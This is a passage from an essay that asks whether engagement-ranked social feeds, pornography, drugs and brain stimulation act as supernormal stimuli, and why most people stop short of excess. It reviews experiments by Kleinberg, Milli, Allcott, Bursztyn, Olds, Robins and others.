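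The ranking depends heavily on the choice of weights. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A pleasant post that a user has a 30% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to scores 0.4. An irritating post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.65, so it ranks first, even though the user is much less likely to like it.

Return visits mostly influence rankings through a slower process of experiments. Companies show a changed ranking to a random group of users, leave everyone else on the old one, and tend to keep the change if the first group comes back more often or stays longer.

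A viewer sees far fewer posts than the ranking system chooses from. Milli and colleagues cite a finding that people viewed about 30 tweets in an average Twitter session. Viewers can skip posts, follow new accounts or leave, but they choose among posts the ranking has already shown them. The ranking draws on a much larger pool and on everybody else's recorded reactions. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites an estimate that more than five billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day. By comparison, Moskowitz had a few thousand tastings to work with for his Dr Pepper flavour.

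The search also extends to new posts, because people who post can see what attracts attention and make more of it. Ranking therefore gradually changes which posts get made as well as the order in which they appear. A food company has to invent its own recipes, whereas a platform has millions of users who do the equivalent work for free.

### A model in which engagement and considered preferences diverge

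A platform could do all this with good intentions and still serve its users badly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. Like the host, a platform sees only what people do.

In their model each user has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and a deliberate self thinks ahead. The authors treat the deliberate self's wants as the user's real ones, so its net benefit stands for considered preferences. A visit to the platform depends on four quantities:

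- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user gives up per item by not doing something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

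The deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the user leaves as soon as an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs *W* and brings nothing. So:

- Expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

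If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberate self stays away altogether and the length is zero. With invented values of *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, raising only *p* has this effect:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

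A company that tracks only engagement sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero net benefit.

Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose each item is worth 1.5 + 0.4*p* instead of a flat 1.5. The net benefit now rises at first, from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, where a visit lasts 11 items. Engagement keeps rising until *p* reaches about 0.9, where a visit lasts almost 19 items and the benefit has fallen to zero. So some optimization for engagement helps the user and more of it takes everything back. From session lengths alone, the company can't tell which side of the peak it is on. (Developers who train chatbots on users' approval have a related problem.)

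In this model a platform can waste all the value it might have given a user, but it can't leave the user worse off than if they had stayed away. That limit depends on users predicting fairly well what a visit will do for them, and on the value of staying away not changing with the number of other people on the platform. Either assumption might fail in practice.

### Twitter with and without the ranking

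Milli and colleagues tested how ranking changed real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, such as how angry the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

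| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations means that a random ranked tweet is angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. That is a real shift, but most people would not call it extreme. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

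The rows about what readers wanted are the most relevant to considered preferences, and they are mixed. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Trials inside Twitter had found that ranking increased the time people spent there. Ranking also increased anger considerably, while serving people's stated wishes about as well as a chronological feed did. This looks like the region past the peak in the Kleinberg model, though the evidence is clear only for politics.

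Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. It was also less hostile, but mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People apparently want some tribal content even on reflection, so a feed that followed their considered preferences perfectly could still divide them.

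The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and a single snapshot can't show long-run effects. Two other experiments provide contrary evidence on how far ranking pushes people towards extremes. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a trial in which Twitter's own team randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. The team found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party.

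### How much use do people regret?

What people say about individual tweets is weak evidence about how they want to spend their time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe the best experiment on that question in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and used an app to record how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomized two treatments independently.

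One intervention paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. If the apps formed no habits, use should have returned to the control group's level as soon as the payments stopped.

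The other treatment let people set daily time limits that they usually could not override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. It is hard to explain why people would pay to restrict their own behaviour unless they expected to do something they didn't want to do.

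The 22 minutes understate the effect, because using the apps less today also weakens the habit and so reduces later use. When Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, although most of the alternatives they tried made it larger. The estimate also implies that people without self-control problems would still have spent about an hour and three quarters a day on these apps.

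Allcott and colleagues' 2026 summary shows that self-control problems affect people unequally, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

These participants predicted their own behaviour well, as the Kleinberg model assumes. The control group underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day. People also foresaw that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they hardly acted on this before the bonus began. They seem to know roughly how they will behave without planning around it.

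The participants' average age was 34, and the experiment predates much of the growth of short videos, which could have made overuse worse. The surveys also guided people through choosing a limit, so a time-limit button without that guidance would probably have a smaller effect.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

If feeds seriously harm the people who use them, leaving should make those people noticeably happier. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The others received $25 for staying off during the first of those weeks.

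People who left Facebook for the full period improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. People who left Instagram improved by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The average psychological intervention achieves about 0.27. In an earlier trial, people who left Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 on a somewhat different measure.

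These gains are small, but the trial did not test life without feeds. According to phone records, participants spent most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, on other apps. They had also agreed to leave for $25 a week, so the sample probably missed the people most attached. Meta's researchers took part in the study, under an agreement that the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

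Everybody else stayed on the platform, too, and that turns out to matter. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a paper that the American Economic Review published in 2025, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students answered under three conditions, with real money at stake:

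| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone while others stay | Students wanted $55 | Students wanted $47 |
| Leave after the researchers had also asked other participating students to leave for pay | Students wanted $39 | Students wanted $37 |
| All participating students leave, including oneself | Students would pay $24 | Students would pay $6 |

The amounts are averages for people who already used the platform. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) puts the average for TikTok at $43 when students who didn't use it are included.

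The students' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes and the invitations, but there would be none to miss if everyone left. So a person can use TikTok every day without any lapse of self-control, be right to do so given what everyone else does, and still wish that it didn't exist.

This undermines the other assumption behind the limit in the Kleinberg model. The value of staying away falls as more people join, so a platform can leave its users worse off than if it had never existed. It also lets firms profit from a proxy value without making their own product satisfy it any better, by making life worse for people who don't buy. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so mark out people who don't own one.

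The students might have answered out of a general dislike of technology companies, so the researchers ran the same procedure with map apps, and people placed a large positive value on the existence of maps. Selection is a bigger worry. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the negative values could be smaller, or vanish, among students who refused. Respondents to the Instagram survey also put the chance of a mass deactivation at only about 45%, although those who thought it more likely gave even more negative answers.

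### The courts on addictive design

American courts have started to hold companies liable for some of these features. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, in the first case of its kind to reach trial. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

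In August Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory over harm to teenagers and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The Korea Times puts the settlement's value at up to $18 billion, and *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts it at $17.1 billion. By the end of October Meta had settled with two more teenagers just before their trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Thousands of similar suits are pending. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

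(A New Mexico judge's $25 billion penalty against Meta, also in October, is about something else. The Indian Express' *How a legal backlash against Big Tech is forcing big changes* explains that the case concerned users' privacy and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica.)

The plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, which is presumably one reason to sue over the design. Blaming these features also makes sense in the Kleinberg model, because both remove a moment when the deliberate self could step in. But a jury's verdict on whether a company wronged one young woman doesn't show how many users the same design harms. The large experiments studied adults and college students, so there is little experimental evidence about the children at the centre of these cases.

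### Is a feed a supernormal stimulus?

Engagement-ranked feeds loosely fit the definition of a superstimulus. Milli and colleagues discuss a theory that people evolved to pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and that ranking for engagement exploits this. Their audit supports the part about emotion, but it compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, and both are modern inventions. Nobody has compared a ranked feed with a natural source of social information, such as village gossip, as the gull experiment compared a red rod with a gull's head.

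I suspect most posts are weaker stimuli than their face-to-face equivalents. An insult from a stranger on a screen surely stirs people less than an insult to their face. But a feed offers an endless supply of moderately interesting social information that takes no effort to reach. That could keep someone scrolling for hours even if no single post triggers an unusually strong response.

The fairest measure of how many people go far is probably the 13% of adults in the Allcott experiment who spent more than 100 minutes a day beyond what they would have chosen. Few of them were wrecking their lives, but twelve hours a week is a serious loss. More than a fifth of the adults lost almost no time.

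### Who uses pornography, and how many have trouble with it

Pornography looks like a better candidate for a supernormal stimulus. Mating directly affects fitness, and a viewer can see more naked strangers in ten minutes than a forager probably saw in years. Large sites also use viewing data to recommend videos, so pornography has much the same kind of outside optimizer as other feeds.

*Gender Differences in Associations Between Problematic Pornography Use and Symptoms of Depression* (De Luca, Ciocca and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which 46% of men and 16% of women had viewed pornography in the previous week. The paper's own data come from the International Sex Survey of 82,243 people in 42 countries. Participants rated 18 statements, such as "I unsuccessfully tried to reduce the amount of pornography I watch", from 1 (never) to 7 (all the time). A total of 76 or more,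 on a scale from 18 to 126, indicates a risk of problematic use.

Men averaged 38.6, gender-diverse people 32.1 and women 24.2. This works out to about 2 out of 7 per statement for men and slightly above "never" for women. *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations*, which uses the same survey, reports that 3.2% of participants scored over the threshold. Only 4 to 10% of the at-risk group had ever sought treatment.

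That 3.2% is the bottom of a wide range. On other questionnaires in the same survey the figure rises as high as 16.6%. Results elsewhere fall in between:

- *Is Compulsive Sexual Behavior Different in Women Compared to Men?* reports that 7.4% of a sample of 14,006 people who had watched pornography in the past year were frequent, problematic users.
- In *Pornography use, demographic and sexual health characteristics among university students*, 39.6% of 450 Iranian students had used pornography in the past year and 9.5% of all the students were problematic users, or about a quarter of those who used it.

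A fivefold spread within a single survey suggests that no natural line separates a habit from a problem. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for a whole population, because people who volunteer for a 25- to 45-minute survey about sex probably differ from those who don't, and the bias could go in either direction.

The questionnaires also ask about conflict and failed attempts to cut down, and a person's moral views affect both. De Luca and colleagues cite research in which people's belief that they were addicted predicted anxiety better than how often they watched did. *Pornography-Watching Disorder and Its Risk Factors Among Young Adults* found problematic viewing to be more common among religious people. Someone who watches once a month and is ashamed of it has gone against their considered preferences, unlike someone who watches daily without regret. The surveys are therefore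 a reasonable guide to regret but a poor one to how intensely people stimulate the drive.

### What pornography does to relationships

Many people believe, on weak evidence, that pornography displaces partnered sex or damages relationships. Either effect would be a close human parallel to a gull abandoning its own egg for a giant fake.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys at one point in time. The Iranian students who used pornography were less satisfied with how often they had sex and reported more sexual distress than those who didn't. In the young-adult survey, problematic viewing was more common among single people. In De Luca's data, higher scores went with more depression and anxiety, but the correlations were 0.25 and 0.21, so each accounts for only about 4 to 6% of the variation in scores. Unhappiness or loneliness might lead people to watch more pornography, and De Luca and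 colleagues say nobody has established which comes first.

Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence. In the panels of the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, about 11% of married people who started watching pornography between two interviews had divorced by the later one, compared with about 6% of those who didn't. But a failing marriage could also lead someone to start watching pornography. Separating these explanations would take something like the Facebook trial, with thousands of couples randomly assigned, and no pornography trial has come near that scale.

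There is also little sign that people prefer pornography to a willing partner, which the comparison with the gulls requires. A video offers more variety than any partner could and is available immediately, but it provides no touch and doesn't respond to the viewer. It probably exceeds the natural stimulus on one or two dimensions and falls well short on the rest. Its main advantage may be that it takes so little effort.

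### Sex without the reproductive cost

The birth control pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and effective contraception has since spread to most of the world. The average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two, partly because of contraception. Contraception let people who had held back from sex for fear of pregnancy have more of it, but it is not a supernormal stimulus, since sex with contraception is at most as intense as sex without it.

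People did have more sex at first. In national surveys, married American women reported having sex an average of roughly seven times in four weeks in 1965 and a little over eight in 1970. Attitudes to sex were also changing in those years, so the pill may have caused only part of the increase. Even if it caused all of it, one extra time a month is a modest response to such a large drop in the risk of pregnancy.

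Over the longer run the trend reversed. In the General Social Survey, American adults in the early 2010s had sex about nine fewer times a year than adults in the late 1990s. In 1990, 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 had sex at least weekly, and by 2024 37% did. Among men aged 18 to 24, the share who had not had sex in the past year rose from about 19% in the early 2000s to 31% in the late 2010s.

People who push the sex drive to an extreme would be among those who have the most sex, and in Britain that group shrank by about a third from around 2000 to around 2011, although contraception was no harder to get. Around 2000, about 20% of British adults aged 16 to 44 reported having sex ten or more times in the past four weeks. Around 2011, the figure was 13% for women and 14% for men.

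Some of the decline in sexual frequency comes from fewer people living with a partner, but frequency also fell among couples. An analysis of the American data up to 2014 found no link between the decline and increased pornography use, and the drop was largest among people who did not watch any. Phones are harder to rule out as a cause because they spread over the same period as many other changes.

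All of these figures are limited because how often a couple has sex depends partly on whichever partner wants it less, so the surveys don't show how often each person would choose to have it. A pornography viewer needs nobody's agreement, pays nothing and can continue at any hour, yet the average man in the 42-country survey still scored about half the threshold for being at risk.

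## Why most people stop short of the extreme

People who could have more of a pleasure may stop because they don't want any more, or because getting more would take too much money or effort or do too much harm to their health. If the second explanation is right, their restraint should weaken as technology makes the pleasure cheaper, easier or safer to get. Most studies of food, feeds and pornography can't separate the two explanations. Research on addictive drugs, brain electrodes and imaginary machines comes closer, because some of it looked at people or animals without the usual limits.

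### Satisficing and the other explanations

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Economists of his day described a person who can list every option, put a value on every outcome and choose the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that anybody does this when a choice is at all complex. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. A player who looks only for clearly won positions can choose a move after examining fewer than 100 of them.

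In Simon's model, a person counts an outcome as satisfactory if it reaches their "aspiration level", and takes the first option they find that is sure to reach it. One of his examples is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon justified treating both prices as simply satisfactory on the grounds that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next.

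The lowest offer a seller should accept then depends on what it costs to wait. Suppose (with invented numbers) that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that waiting for each new one costs $1,250. The seller should set the minimum so that the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it. With a minimum of *t* thousand dollars, the expected gain is (20 − *t*)²/20 thousand, so the best minimum is $15,000, and the seller sees two offers on average. If waiting costs only $50, the best minimum is $19,000, and the seller sees about ten. Simon thought people's aspiration levels adjust through experience rather than by this calculation, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they aren't. On either account, people who satisfice because searching is hard become more demanding when it gets easier.

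Simon's other defence of the seller was that extra money might be worth little beyond a certain point. Such satiation can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. A seller who stopped at $16,000 to avoid more waiting would still gladly take $25,000 if the buyer offered it on the spot, whereas a seller with as much money as they could use would hardly care.

Some philosophers defend a stronger kind of satisficing, in which a person may reasonably turn down something better even when taking it requires no sacrifice. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) discusses the view's best-known defender, Michael Slote, and separates an absolute form, in which a person can stop at a level that is good enough in itself, from a comparative form, in which they can stop reasonably close to the best available. If technology made the best available pleasure ten times greater, an absolute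 satisficer would stay at the same level, while a comparative satisficer would move most of the way to the new maximum.

Other explanations of restraint make predictions of their own:

| Explanation | Why the person stops | What the person does when more becomes cheap and easy to get |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing to save effort | Looking further isn't worth the trouble | Gets more demanding, and accepts anything better that someone hands over |
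| Satiation | More of it is worth little, or feels unpleasant | Refuses more of the same, but may want something different |
| Competing drives | Other things they want need the time, money or health | Goes somewhat further, and much further if the other things disappear |
| Learning from bad consequences | Earlier excess hurt | Overshoots at first and then cuts back, unless the new version is harmless |
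| Deliberate refusal | They would rather not be someone who does this | Changes little, and may even pay for help in refusing |
| Lack of money or access | They can't get more | Increases use quickly |

Most real cases involve several of these reasons at once. For instance, the people in the Allcott experiment who set time limits on their social media use were refusing deliberately, but presumably because the apps took time from other things they wanted.

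### Most people who try a drug don't become dependent on it

Drugs are a harder test than food, because they act on the brain's reward system without much need for a taste or a texture. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, estimated from a large American survey how likely users of four drugs were to become dependent. Dependence is a clinical diagnosis based on signs such as withdrawal, a growing tolerance and failed attempts to stop. Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects research findings, quotes their estimates for the first ten years of use, which appear here beside the lifetime ones:

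| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some point in life | Time for half of the cases to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 years |

Cougle (2021) notes that other estimates typically give a similar ranking, with nicotine at the top and cannabis at the bottom. About four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. This figure overstates people's restraint, because it includes those who took cocaine once and never encountered it again.

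The ten-year column is more surprising, because almost the same share of nicotine and cocaine users have become dependent by then, and the large lifetime gap opens up later. The obvious explanation is that a smoker can buy cigarettes in any town for forty years, while most cocaine users eventually lose touch with a supplier or decide that getting the drug isn't worth the trouble. If so, nicotine's 67.5% lifetime figure reflects easy supply as much as the pull of the drug.

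The percentages also depend on who counts as a user. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* summarizes an older survey, which found that about 32% of tobacco users and 15% of alcohol users had become dependent. The newer survey probably left out people who had smoked only a few cigarettes, which would make its figure for nicotine much higher.

### Rats and people with electrodes in their brains

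Wireheading is the most direct test of what an animal does when it can trigger its own reward system. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to get a weak electric current to certain parts of the brain. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the research that followed. Each press of a pedal gave at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again for more. Without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in the best spot, rats pressed as many as 7,000 times an hour.

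Olds also tested how much pain rats would endure for the current. He made them cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next few stimulations, and increased the shock until they gave up. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food. When Olds left one rat with the pedal for two days, it pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

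How much the rats stimulated themselves depended on where the electrode was. Olds found no satiation with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps to control hunger and sex. With electrodes further forward, one rat pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day. Satiation therefore depends on particular circuits, and a stimulus that bypasses them can prevent it.

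Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes an experiment in which two rats each had two levers. Both levers stimulated the rat's brain, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Over four to six hours, both rats kept pressing and switched between the levers, which held the current in a fairly narrow, moderate range instead of pushing it ever higher. Part of the reason may be that a stronger current spreads to neighbouring cells where stimulation is unpleasant, which is how Olds explained dips in pressing at some current levels.

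One objection is that a rat alone in a box has nothing else to do, and this has some force for drugs. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports experiments in which rats could choose between cocaine and sweetened water, with the relative effort required for each varied. Most rats chose the water, but a few preferred cocaine. The researchers suggest that most rats in standard experiments take cocaine only because no other reward is available. The objection seems weaker for brain stimulation, at least at some sites. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had one short session a day to press for either food or hypothalamic stimulation. They spent so much of it on stimulation that some starved.

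Very few people have been able to stimulate their own brains as the rats could. From the 1950s on, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in psychiatric and neurological patients, work that was later heavily criticized on ethical grounds. One young man, known as B-19, had a portable stimulator for three hours at a time and pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a session. He protested whenever the staff took it away. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had given her a stimulator for chronic pain. It also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to it, and then demanded it back.

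A German man with an electrode for severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder behaved more like the rats with two levers. When his doctors tried different voltages, he found the happiness at the highest one overwhelming and preferred a lower setting, although he later asked for a little more than they thought he needed. We can't infer how most people would behave from three patients, all of them seriously ill. But their cases show that a person can go as far as the rats did, and that someone can want the stimulation badly while also wanting to be free of it.

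### Would people choose unlimited pleasure?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Once plugged in, they would not know the experiences were artificial. Most people say they would refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% refused in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, and 71% in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Nozick concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

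The main objection is that people prefer whatever situation they are already in, a tendency called status quo bias. To test for it, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told American students in 2010 to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they would unplug. Each version of the question went to only 24 students. In the version where real life was a sentence in a maximum-security prison, three students (13%) chose to leave, and summaries of the study often present this as the overall result. About half chose to leave in the other two versions, one with no details about real life and one that promised a rich artist's life in Monaco.

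Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias in another way, by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in an experience machine. 55% chose the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still attributes the refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion rather than to a love of reality. But if only bias and caution kept people out, nearly everyone should choose the machine once both were removed, and in these studies only about half do. This suggests that a large share of people care about reality or about something that goes with it.

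Many refusals also had nothing to do with a preference for reality. In Weijers's study, 34% of those who declined gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had told his readers to set such concerns aside. Philosophers discard these answers because they want to know whether pleasure is all that makes a life good for the person living it. But an answer like "I can't leave my husband and son" is about the best evidence there is of what stops people, because the person has a competing want that would remain even if the machine worked perfectly.

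Whether people refuse depends on what they would have to give up. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that gives people the pleasure without changing how they perceive the world, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. About half were evidently willing to raise their pleasure artificially if they could keep the rest of their lives.

*How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, a 2018 paper, tested restraint more generally by asking people to choose their ideal level of several good things without practical limits. Its two surveys had 2,392 and 6,239 participants. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that people typically wanted about 70 to 80% of the possible health, happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which roughly one person in fifty reaches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around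 the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* adds that many more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness. Even with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median ideal lifespan was only 120 years.

If people meant these answers, they are satisficing in the absolute sense or expect to be sated, since the question included no downside to having more. But the answers may be a poor guide to behaviour. Nobody knows what 100% pleasure would feel like, so a person may choose 75% because the top of any scale sounds unhealthy. Someone who says 120 years would be enough could well want another ten at 119, just as people who watch six episodes in a row rarely planned to.

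### Heroin in Vietnam and after

Around 1971, many American soldiers in Vietnam could get heroin that was about 90% pure and cost roughly $6 a day. President Nixon's government feared that large numbers of addicted soldiers would soon be back home, and it commissioned the epidemiologist Lee Robins to follow the men who returned in September 1971. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) summarizes her results. Robins interviewed about 95% of the men she had selected, tested their urine and checked their answers against army records.

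Of the men in Robins's random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. In their first year back, 10% used it at all and just under 1% became addicted again. *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*, a blog post that quotes at length from a later report by Robins, shows that only 12% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam relapsed into addiction over three years, although almost half used heroin again at least once. Of former addicts who had taken no narcotics for two years, 4% reported a craving.

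The same men became addicted in one place and mostly recovered in another, so means or surroundings must have mattered a great deal. Hall and Weier attribute the change to differences in price, purity, availability and social acceptance. At home a $20 bag was about 10% pure, and injecting was the only efficient way to take it, whereas two thirds of users in Vietnam had smoked it. But the veterans said that heroin was easy to find where they lived, and that they avoided it because they feared addiction, ill health and arrest, and because their friends and family disapproved. The blog post concludes that most veterans "no longer wanted to use", but this was partly because using had become more expensive, more dangerous and more shameful.

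Two facts complicate the story of their recovery. The army tested every man's urine before departure and kept those who failed in Vietnam for about two weeks of detoxification, so the men were past the worst of withdrawal when they got home. Drinking also increased as heroin use fell. Many of these young men had found alcohol hard to get in Vietnam, but by the three-year follow-up more than one in three had a serious drinking problem. Some seem to have switched to whichever drug was easier to get.

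Robins's results from Vietnam itself are better evidence of restraint under easy access. Dealers or fellow soldiers had offered heroin to 85% of the men, often soon after they arrived, and 35% tried it. Most of the men who had access to cheap, pure heroin therefore never took any, even during a frightening and boring year. The men showed restraint mainly by not starting, since those who did start had much less success in staying moderate. Of all users, 54% became addicted, as did 73% of those who used heroin at least five times.

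Other changes in supply had similar effects. Hall and Weier describe how a glut of cheap, smokable heroin in Australia in the 1990s drew in middle-class users, until an abrupt shortage at the end of 2000 ended the epidemic. In the United States, five states required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on triplicate forms when Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Abby Alpert and colleagues found that these states received about half as much OxyContin per person as the others, and that their overdose deaths grew more slowly for two decades. An increase in supply can thus kill many people even if most of those exposed do not become addicted. A 2015 review by Kevin Vowles and colleagues estimated that 8 to 12% of patients on long-term opioids for chronic pain are addicted.

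Higher prices also reduce use, though less than one might expect. In a reply to the blog post, an economist who has studied methamphetamine reports that when two disruptions to the supply of its ingredients raised the price, a 10% increase cut use by 2 to 3%.

### Are legal pleasures a fairer test?

People may avoid heroin because it could kill them or put them in prison. If so, their restraint is weak evidence about how they handle pleasure itself. The veterans' own reasons support this explanation. A fairer test would use something legal, cheap and respectable.

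Cigarettes met that description in the middle of the twentieth century. In 1965 about 42% of American adults smoked, including around half of men. By the early 2020s, after decades of health warnings, taxes and smoking bans, this had fallen to about 11%. Much of Americans' current restraint towards cigarettes therefore comes from cost, social pressure and knowledge of the harm, as the objection would predict. But even in 1965, about half of men and most women did not smoke, and smokers typically settled at around a pack a day rather than smoking continuously.

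As American states legalized cannabis, strong products became easy to buy, and the number of people who use it daily or almost daily rose from under a million in 1992 to 17.7 million in 2022, according to the drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins. The United States now has more daily cannabis users than daily drinkers. Part of the rise may come from people being more willing to admit they use cannabis now that it is no longer a crime. Still, the great majority of adults don't use it daily, and about three quarters of people who drink alcohol, which has been legal for much longer, never become dependent.

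Coffee is perhaps the best test, because it carries almost no stigma and little risk. Most American adults have caffeine every day, but the average intake is only about two cups of coffee's worth. Somebody who drinks eight cups gets shaky and sleeps badly. When a pleasure has no legal or social limits, almost everyone uses it, mostly in moderation, provided that too much of it feels bad. Large doses of opioids, by contrast, do not feel bad before they stop the user's breathing.

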